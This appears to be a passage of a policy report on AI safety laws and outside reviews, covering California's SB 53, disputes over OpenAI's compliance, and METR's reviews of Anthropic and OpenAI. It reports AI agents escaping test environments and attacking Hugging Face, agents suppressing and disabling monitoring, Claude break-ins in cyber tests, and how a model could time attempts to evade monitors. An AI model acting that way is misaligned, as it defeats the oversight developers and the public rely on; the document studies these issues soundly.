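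The summaries on internal use are the most unusual requirement. Developers typically use their newest models internally before outsiders can try them, and a model that writes code on the company's servers can do damage there. The EU's research exemption may exclude such accidents, but California's law expressly covers internal use. The requirement's weakness is that the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, receives only a summary, which the public cannot obtain through a records request.

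### Companies bound by their own rules

The central provision, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it then applies, the decision to release a model, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased models, and the risk that a model evades oversight.

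The state lets the company choose its approach to each of these. Halden could set its threshold for dangerous hacking at 30% of simulated networks or at 90%. But if it publishes a 30% threshold and promises to filter requests to any model that exceeds it, it has to install the filter. Before 2026, a company that abandoned such a promise mainly risked embarrassment. Now the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million per violation.

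SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that honestly misunderstood its own framework could still be liable for failing to follow it.

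The fines are small, since a single maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If Halden's new model would earn $3 million a day, postponing the launch for three weeks to build the filter would cost $63 million. The fine alone would not persuade Halden to wait, so the law depends heavily on bad publicity and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the state. Smaller frontier developers face no fine under this law because the penalty section covers only large ones.

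A large developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Suppose Halden raises its threshold from 30% to 50% on 1 March and, on 2 March, releases a model that scored 40%. The public might not see the new framework until the end of the month. But the transparency report is due by release day, and its summary of the risk assessment might reveal the change earlier.

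### Incidents and whistleblowers

A "critical safety incident" can be any of four things:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

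If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Under this list, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models may not have been a critical safety incident. Unless somebody was hurt or the damage was enormous, only the last item could cover it, and only if the models had deceived OpenAI. A law about frontier risk should make clear whether a company has to report that its AI broke into another company.

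From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed. A low number in the first summary could mean that little went wrong or that most of what went wrong fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

Employees may be a better source than incident reports on whether a company's published claims are accurate. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who warns the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

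SB 53's definition of a covered employee includes only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law would not protect an engineer on Halden's billing team who noticed that the published test score was wrong, although older California law protects employees in general who report violations to the authorities.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

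The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. That rating means the model could facilitate significant cyber harm, especially if automated or used at scale.

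*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards when a model has high cyber risk. These are meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do, presumably because a model skilled at hacking is more dangerous if it also pursues its own aims. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped this required step, saying the company did not appear to have put the safeguards in place before the release.

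OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The quoted phrase comes from the safety report OpenAI published with the model. The company conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said the report was meant to clarify it. OpenAI argued that the safeguards were not required because GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

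There were disagreements about both the rule and the model. On the rule, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that even if they were ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. This is a good argument because OpenAI wrote the framework and could have changed the sentence at any time. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for frameworks.

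To assess whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, OpenAI relied on "proxy evaluations" and the judgement of its internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It has acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes it harder to accept a confident claim that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant, though it doesn't prove that the model had it. Unlike the EU's code, California's law requires a developer to allow for errors in its tests only if the developer promised a safety margin in its framework.

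The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. If a court ever decides the matter, OpenAI's good faith may protect its statements about compliance, but that good faith would not settle whether the company had to install the safeguards.

### Does the law reward vague frameworks?

The dispute was possible because OpenAI's framework attached safeguards to a named risk level, which outsiders could compare with the release. Suppose Halden's rival publishes a framework that promises only to "consider cyber test results and apply proportionate safeguards". Each company then releases a model that broke into 40% of the simulated networks, and neither installs a filter. Halden can be fined for breaking its 30% rule, but the rival can argue that it considered the result and thought its existing safeguards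 proportionate.

Companies therefore have a legal reason to make fewer or looser promises. They can also make clear promises that require very little. If OpenAI added "in conjunction with" to its framework, it would make the text more precise but weaken the duty. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, described the law's minimum requirements as little more than adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

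A framework has to address thresholds and safeguards, so the attorney general could argue that a page of generalities is not a "compliant document" and therefore violates the law. But that argument would have little support, because the law only requires a company to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. The EU code's requirement for measurable tiers probably does more to discourage vague frameworks, though a company could still give EU regulators a detailed framework and publish a looser one in California.

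Researchers could compare the frameworks that companies published before and after January 2026 to see whether they became more or less specific, by counting the numerical thresholds and the promises that depend on words like "appropriate". The EU's duties began in August 2025, so companies that had not signed its code, such as Meta, would make a useful comparison if California's law covers them. If a company removed numerical thresholds from its framework in early 2026, that would be fairly good evidence that the law encourages vagueness, especially if the company's published justification was weak.

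*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats how much detail to require as one of the choices California still has to make. Requiring at least one measurable threshold for each type of catastrophic risk would be a modest start. Companies could still set absurdly high thresholds, but readers would be able to see them.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

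Attorney General Rob Bonta has since taken much stronger action against OpenAI over a different event. His office opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and then served the company with a subpoena, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office is monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law.

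Bonta sued on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that hundreds of AI agents took part in an attack that lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped the test environment. By his account, the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

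OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit seemed to single out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

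The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. An unfair competition case can rest on the breach of another statute, so SB 53 may still be relevant. But the older laws suit Bonta's aims better. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

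Bonta's accusations are close to what SB 53 prohibits. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. If those policies were part of the published framework, breaking them would also have violated SB 53. He also notes OpenAI's disclosure in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This incident is closer than the Hugging Face attack to the fourth type of critical safety incident, but to qualify it would still have to involve deception and a materially higher catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported it, because incident reports are confidential.

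### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely. The New York State Senate's text uses almost the same words for the transparency report and the ban on false statements. Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) explains that New York also requires a published framework and confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months. The main difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. New York shortens this to 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent.

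A short reporting deadline gets a warning to officials while they can still help, but the first report will contain more guesses. Since California lets companies amend a report later, it could probably shorten its deadline without losing much accuracy.

Illinois has also passed a law built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Because the three state laws are similar, a company can write one framework for all of them, but a misleading sentence in it could then get the company into legal trouble in more than one state.

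### Trust first, verify later?

The Carnegie report makes the most careful case for starting with disclosure. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. It proposes a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies with the expertise design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check the claims. The results should then help lawmakers write better rules. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours lighter regulation, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

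One case already offers some support for this view. Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had nothing to compare OpenAI's release against. Within weeks, SB 53 turned a disputed sentence in a company policy into a legal question.

SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. It gives officials no right to test a model or inspect the records behind a published result. For example, an official who reads that GPT-5.3-Codex lacks long-range autonomy has no right under the law to rerun the test. Large developers must disclose the extent to which they involved outside evaluators, but they don't have to involve any unless their frameworks promise it.

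A subpoena can fill part of the gap, but it normally comes after something has gone wrong, and a dispute over documents after an attack is a poor substitute for having someone check the test environment beforehand. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative.

Legislators considered requiring annual outside audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to a 2025 California Assembly committee analysis. The amendments it describes would have allowed time for the young AI auditing industry to grow, but the final law does not require such audits. An outside auditor would have had to decide what OpenAI's framework meant and could have examined the proxy tests.

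### California's next steps

California has passed two laws that could provide the missing auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organisations" to assess the safety of AI systems and models. It cleared the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 in August 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

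An earlier draft of SB 813 suggests how verification might work. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, a commission would write two sets of standards. The minimum set would test whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced set would test whether it went substantially beyond them. Only specially qualified auditors could apply the advanced set. The commission would also have procedures for suspending auditors or ending their registration, which New York City never had for firms that audit hiring tools. The final law may differ from this draft.

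The auditor register will matter less if few laws require an audit. A 2025 version of AB 1405 that the California Senate analysed required auditors to enrol before conducting any "covered audit", defined as an audit that a state statute requires from an independent third party. SB 53 requires no audit, so Halden could decline to hire an auditor. If the final law kept that definition, an auditor Halden did hire could check its framework without enrolling.

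A state report published on 18 November 2026 recommends closing this gap. Newsom had ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws and asked a group of experts for further changes. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main proposals:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Companies would undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.
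- They would report more types of incident.
- They would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

These are recommendations, so companies do not yet have to follow them. Together they would abandon the main idea of SB 53, that a developer chooses its own rules. In the announcement, Newsom criticized the federal government for leaving regulation to AI companies, "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". California's own law has a similar problem, although it at least requires developers to publish their rules.

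State standards would largely remove companies' incentive to write vague frameworks. If California set the hacking threshold and the safeguards that go with it, Halden and its rival would face the same test whatever their frameworks promised. But officials could choose badly, or keep a threshold after new models had made it meaningless. The Carnegie report's warning about premature rules applies most strongly to exact thresholds like this one.

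Independent testing carries less of that risk, because testers can adapt their methods as models change. It also addresses the problem SB 53 has most plainly failed to solve. A tester with access to GPT-5.3-Codex before its release could have tried to measure its autonomy, or at least reported that nobody yet knew how. California would still have to decide who chooses and pays the testers, and whether a company may release a model that fails their tests.

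## Outside reviews of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety claims

SB 53 does not give California's officials the right to test a frontier model, but in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each let outsiders examine part of their safety work. METR, an evaluation group, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR published both sets of results in October.

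### What the law required

No law required either review or the Risk Report, the Anthropic document that METR reviewed. Anthropic writes its risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company calls a "voluntary framework" (Anthropic, 2026). It has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law and tests new models against both.

| Document or arrangement | Basis |
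|---|---|
| Published safety framework | California's law |
| Public summary of risk assessments when a model comes out | California's law |
| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | California's law |
| Model Report to the EU's AI Office | The EU code, which both companies chose to sign |
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Anthropic's own policy |
| METR's review of the Risk Report | An agreement with Anthropic |
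| The test of OpenAI's monitoring | An agreement with OpenAI |

California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise found only in Anthropic's voluntary policy is probably much harder to enforce. The state's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk could still apply to the Risk Report. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who also criticised OpenAI's framework, complained that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

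Anthropic's policy provides for outside review. According to the company, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold it to its public mission, has been able to request a review and approve the reviewer since April 2026. But Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested an outside review of the August report.

### Anthropic's case for low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the company's models as of 15 July. It first discusses misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic worries that a misaligned model with broad access to a company's or government's systems could tamper with them, for example by altering the results of safety research.

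The argument rests on eight claims, mainly about Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model that Anthropic had not released.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight in secret | Anthropic's tests of such abilities |
| 2. Known misalignment would do little harm | The misbehaviour seen so far was not catastrophic, and the models seemed to be trying to finish their tasks |
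| 3. Severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Earlier models with similar training showed none, and models that Anthropic deliberately made misaligned were easy to spot |
| 4. Severe misalignment in particular situations would do little harm | Similar but weaker evidence, and the models' limited abilities |
| 5. Anthropic would probably stop harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | A model would need several attempts, and monitoring would probably catch one |
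| 6. It would be "somewhat likely" to stop harm from the kind in claim 3 | Anthropic relies more on this kind being improbable |
| 7. The report considers the right dangers | Anthropic's best attempt to list them, which produced eight pathways to harm |
| 8. Deliberate sabotage of a model is a low risk | It would be difficult, and few people would have a motive |

The first claim, that Anthropic has seen no severe misalignment, supports most of the others. It is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed a misaligned model. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault, and that a sound model always has a clean record. A clean record lowers the chance of a fault to about 2% if Anthropic would catch a faulty model 80% of the time, but only to about 9% if it would catch one 10% of the time.

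Anthropic lists this weakness among the report's limitations, along with the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, but Claude can't provide an independent check on whether it is hiding something itself.

The report does contain bad news about Anthropic, which raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". A later Anthropic system card attributes the change to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic also disclosed that its bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. No law covered so far would clearly have required the company to publish that.

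### Why METR agreed with the conclusion but not the argument

METR's best guess was that the risk from the July models was indeed low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) nevertheless called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk.

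METR agreed with the rating mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Good safeguards can still work as models become more capable, but limited abilities no longer keep the risk low. Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.1, whose overall cyber abilities it describes as the strongest of any model it had released. METR's agreement about the July models is therefore weak evidence about the new model.

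METR read the internal version of the report, while the public got a redacted one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Claim 5 depends on that monitoring. If a share *m* of a model's activity is monitored, and the monitor detects a harmful attempt within that share with probability *d*, the chance of catching at least one of *k* independent harmful attempts is 1 − (1 − *m* × *d*)^*k*. The numbers below are invented, and each row assumes five attempts.

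| Share of activity monitored | Chance of recognising an attempt | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | 92% |
| 40% | 50% | 67% |
| 40% | 25% | 41% |

A model that could tell when nobody was watching might do much better than any of these rows shows, because it could make its attempts only then.

The withheld examples didn't change METR's overall conclusion, because METR based it on the models' limits. But members of the public who read only the redacted report would have trusted the safeguards too much, and they couldn't have found that out without METR.

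The review was still limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report. They could judge whether its evidence supported its claims but couldn't verify the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments. That counts in Anthropic's favour, although a reviewer who knows the client can block publication may write more cautiously from the start.

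### More access and more redactions

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February report on a different danger, that AI could automate research and development (R&D) and so speed up progress beyond anyone's control. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its "very low" rating, which relied on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards, so the review probably improved the document, but that alone does not make the model safer.

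Anthropic then gave METR much more access. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes an arrangement, announced by Anthropic on 15 October, that gave six METR staff company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic also gave up any veto over the publication of METR's risk analysis.

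The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. This disagreement matters because crossing a threshold is supposed to have consequences under the company's own policy.

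Readers could check very little of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason, since publishing the details could worsen the risk under review. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss. The public still has to trust METR, rather than Anthropic, about much of the evidence.

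### An incident that Anthropic had missed

The most concrete benefit of METR's involvement was that it led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed, before METR had read anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found the three break-ins by Claude that it disclosed that month. In August, while collecting transcripts to send to METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts.

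Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Anthropic says it found the missing transcripts as a direct result of preparing material for METR, an outside reviewer. That discovery led to the broader search. Anthropic might eventually have found the transcripts without METR, but few of the assessment laws covered so far have produced such a clear record of cause and effect.

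### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI's staff use AI agents that write and run code inside the company, and a monitoring system checks the agents' actions for signs of misalignment. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week test of that system, from 21 July to 11 August. Rein and Kaufman could read OpenAI's code, internal documents and the monitor's configuration, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They tried to estimate how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether an agent could in principle evade it.

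The reviewers found several gaps, including that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the test began. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. The reviewers gave OpenAI a 61-page internal report. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published in October, OpenAI states that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

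OpenAI closed the gap after the reviewers found it, but the review may not have caused the whole change. The reviewers tested the system as it stood on 21 July and did not assess changes that OpenAI was already making. OpenAI also had another strong reason to act, because it disclosed the Hugging Face attack that same month. It would probably have extended its monitoring to tests and training even without the review.

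The review deserves more credit for the repairs of particular flaws, because OpenAI did not know about some of them and so could not already have been fixing them. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but that METR had not evaluated this claim. OpenAI could largely settle whether the review prompted each change by publishing when it planned the change, without revealing how any of the flaws worked. A second test would show whether the patches work.

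### The people who write and supply the reports

Outside reviewers depend on employees to explain what the documents leave out. In October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

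The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR but gave no further details, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

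Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what information it thinks the three mishandled. A company must be able to punish real leaks, or it would never give outsiders access to its code. But OpenAI's vagueness also does harm, because an engineer whom METR interviews next year will not know which answers could get them fired and will be safer saying less.

California's whistleblower rules may not protect that engineer, because they don't cover disclosures to METR. A law that relies on outside reviewers should protect people who answer the reviewers' questions honestly.

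David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. One person's view of the company's culture is limited evidence and doesn't show that any particular report was wrong, but Robinson was unusually well placed to compare what OpenAI published with how it worked.

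### Amodei's proposal to make outside review compulsory

In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the comparison is badly wrong, because METR has too few staff and any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic wants. He also quotes METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR's sharp criticism of the Risk Report shows that those ties have not made its approval automatic. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

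Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, proposes addressing this by law. Frontier developers would face mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside their offices. The government could block risky training, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

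Compulsory access would not solve every problem with the reviews. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to speak of "auditing" and "verifying" because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against accounting standards, but METR had no such standard for "low" risk. Cotra's argument is a good reason to publish as much evidence as possible, so that other researchers can develop the methods. It is less of a reason to keep evaluators out, since METR learned about the weaker monitoring from material the public never saw.

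David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic could afford assessments more easily than a new rival could, and a 60-day wait would also slow the companies trying to overtake it. In October, Mowshowitz reported on a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have overridden significant parts of state law. A similar federal law could weaken California's rules, perhaps including its new ones on independent verifiers.

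But Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which is an odd thing to want if the company only seeks protection from competitors. In his reply to Calvin, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 when AI regulation was politically risky, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. Anthropic could gain from the plan even if it makes AI safer, so Sacks's charge is mostly a reason to read the details closely. The most important details are who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether a developer can remove them, and how much of their findings the developer can redact.

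## What assessment duties change inside organisations

Gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer led Anthropic staff to find a security incident the company had missed. Companies rarely publish such a clear record of why they did something, so researchers who want to know what an assessment duty changes inside a company usually have to interview its employees or study the documents it produces.

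### Two accounts of what a duty does

Suppose an engineer at Tamis, the fictional CV-scoring company, suspects that its tool penalises career gaps. A proper test would delay the next release by two weeks, and her manager has no budget for it. Then a law requires a risk assessment. On the optimistic account, she can now say that Tamis needs the test to comply, and her manager can justify the cost to the board, even if nobody at Tamis cares more about fairness than before.

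In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst connects this account with research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who argued that companies took privacy more seriously once it became part of their ordinary analysis of business risk.

On the pessimistic account, the manager adds a line to the risk file saying that Tamis "monitors" career gaps, and the release goes out on time. Lauren Edelman described something like this in American employment discrimination law. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they decided for themselves and set up human resources offices, diversity officers and training. Managers talked more about diversity than about discrimination, because diversity was easier to justify on business grounds. Judges then accepted the offices and procedures as evidence that an employer was obeying the law, even where the workplace was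 no more equal. Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy law. He also found that companies took data security more seriously than their customers' privacy, because security had a clearer effect on profits.

Symbolic compliance is so hard to undo because judges play a part in it. Colorado's 2024 act would have gone further by writing into law a presumption that a company with the right paperwork had used reasonable care.

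Either account could describe the same compliance office. Edelman accepts that compliance staff who believe in a law's aims can make these structures more effective, so a lot depends on whom Tamis hires and whether anyone listens to them.

### Why Selbst would still require assessments

Selbst largely accepts the pessimistic account. Only the company knows how it built its system, so an assessment duty has to leave the company some discretion. Commercial pressure will affect how it uses that discretion. He expects assessments to improve design only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance".

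Selbst still sees a use for assessments because they also give lawmakers information, which does not require every company to cooperate. Suppose 20 of 100 hiring-software companies honestly record that their models penalised career gaps. Lawmakers could then ban that specific penalty for all 100 companies. Someone would first have to collect the records, and Selbst suggests that regulators could summarise what they learn without publishing each company's assessment. To do this under the EU's AI Act, authorities would have to request many technical files.

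Selbst also thinks that assessments could change an industry's habits over time, because companies copy competitors that seem successful and professionals with the same training bring similar methods to different employers. Bad habits can spread the same way. Waldman watched privacy professionals share their protocols at industry conferences, and both he and Edelman seem to think that this sort of copying lowers standards. In a study of trucking that Selbst cites, companies with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to do more for the environment than the law required, while fierce competition left smaller companies little room to do so. This suggests that a well-known company is more likely than a start-up like Tamis to set a good example.

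His main remedy is for the law to set some minimum results, since companies can only redefine what a law leaves vague. For instance, a rule might cap the difference in error rates between groups. But companies may then aim for the minimum and treat the regulator as an opponent. That risk seems acceptable where regulators can measure the harm fairly well, as they can with selection rates.

### What employees tell researchers

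The broadest evidence comes from *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 161 peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. "Responsible AI" here includes work on fairness, privacy, safety and explaining a model's decisions. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, which may bias it. Selbst is another of the nine, so the review's warnings about symbolic compliance are not independent of his argument.

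Some of the findings support the optimistic account. Employees often used the risk of breaking the law to persuade managers to fund responsible AI work. This worked especially well in companies that already had strong legal and compliance departments, and laws that had not yet taken effect could help too. In the four studies that compared how practitioners ranked different concerns, privacy consistently came first, which Deng and colleagues link to existing privacy laws.

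Practice also became more organised. In early studies, many participants had never tested a model for fairness, and some who found a bias did so by chance. From 2023, many described established procedures, and in some companies good documentation counted towards an employee's performance targets.

But the barriers that employees described are large:

- More than 120 of the studies mention that companies put responsible AI work behind other AI development. Teams were short of staff and time, and start-ups had the most trouble.
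- More than 120 found that people lacked the expertise for the work, including some whose job it was. Some applied every fairness metric in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that the model was fair.
- More than 100 found that guidelines and tools were too general for the product at hand.
- Companies struggled to involve outsiders. Medical experts were expensive and busy, and privacy rules made it hard to show them the data.

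The strongest evidence against the optimistic account comes from a few studies of finance, human resources and health care, where privacy and discrimination laws already applied. Companies in these fields often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely assigned people who knew how to do it. If Tamis did the same, its engineer would persuade the company to require a test but have nobody qualified to run it.

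Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants, and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can show that something happens and how, but not how often, because people who volunteer to talk about responsible AI probably care more about it than their colleagues do. If an engineer describes using a law to get a test funded, that has happened at least once, unless she is mistaken or lying. But she can't know what her company would have done without the law.

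One study in the review interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that AI ethics had become a more important issue. Interviewing the same people twice is an improvement, but the study recorded their impressions rather than what their companies built. ChatGPT also came out between the two rounds, which would have made almost anyone in the industry think more about AI ethics.

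Ratings of assessment forms have a similar limitation. In *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) developed a form with staff at a large technology company and filled it in for a tool that monitors employees' behaviour in meetings. Thirteen practitioners and compliance experts gave the form average scores of about 4 out of 5 on four criteria, and participants imagined using it to guide design as well as to prove compliance. These responses are encouraging about the form, but they don't show that anyone changed the meeting tool.

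### What developers write in public

Studying documents avoids relying on people's memories. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, for mentions of the EU's AI Act. They covered about 4.2 million "cards" (pages where developers describe a model, dataset or application), as well as discussions and developers' notes on changes to their files.

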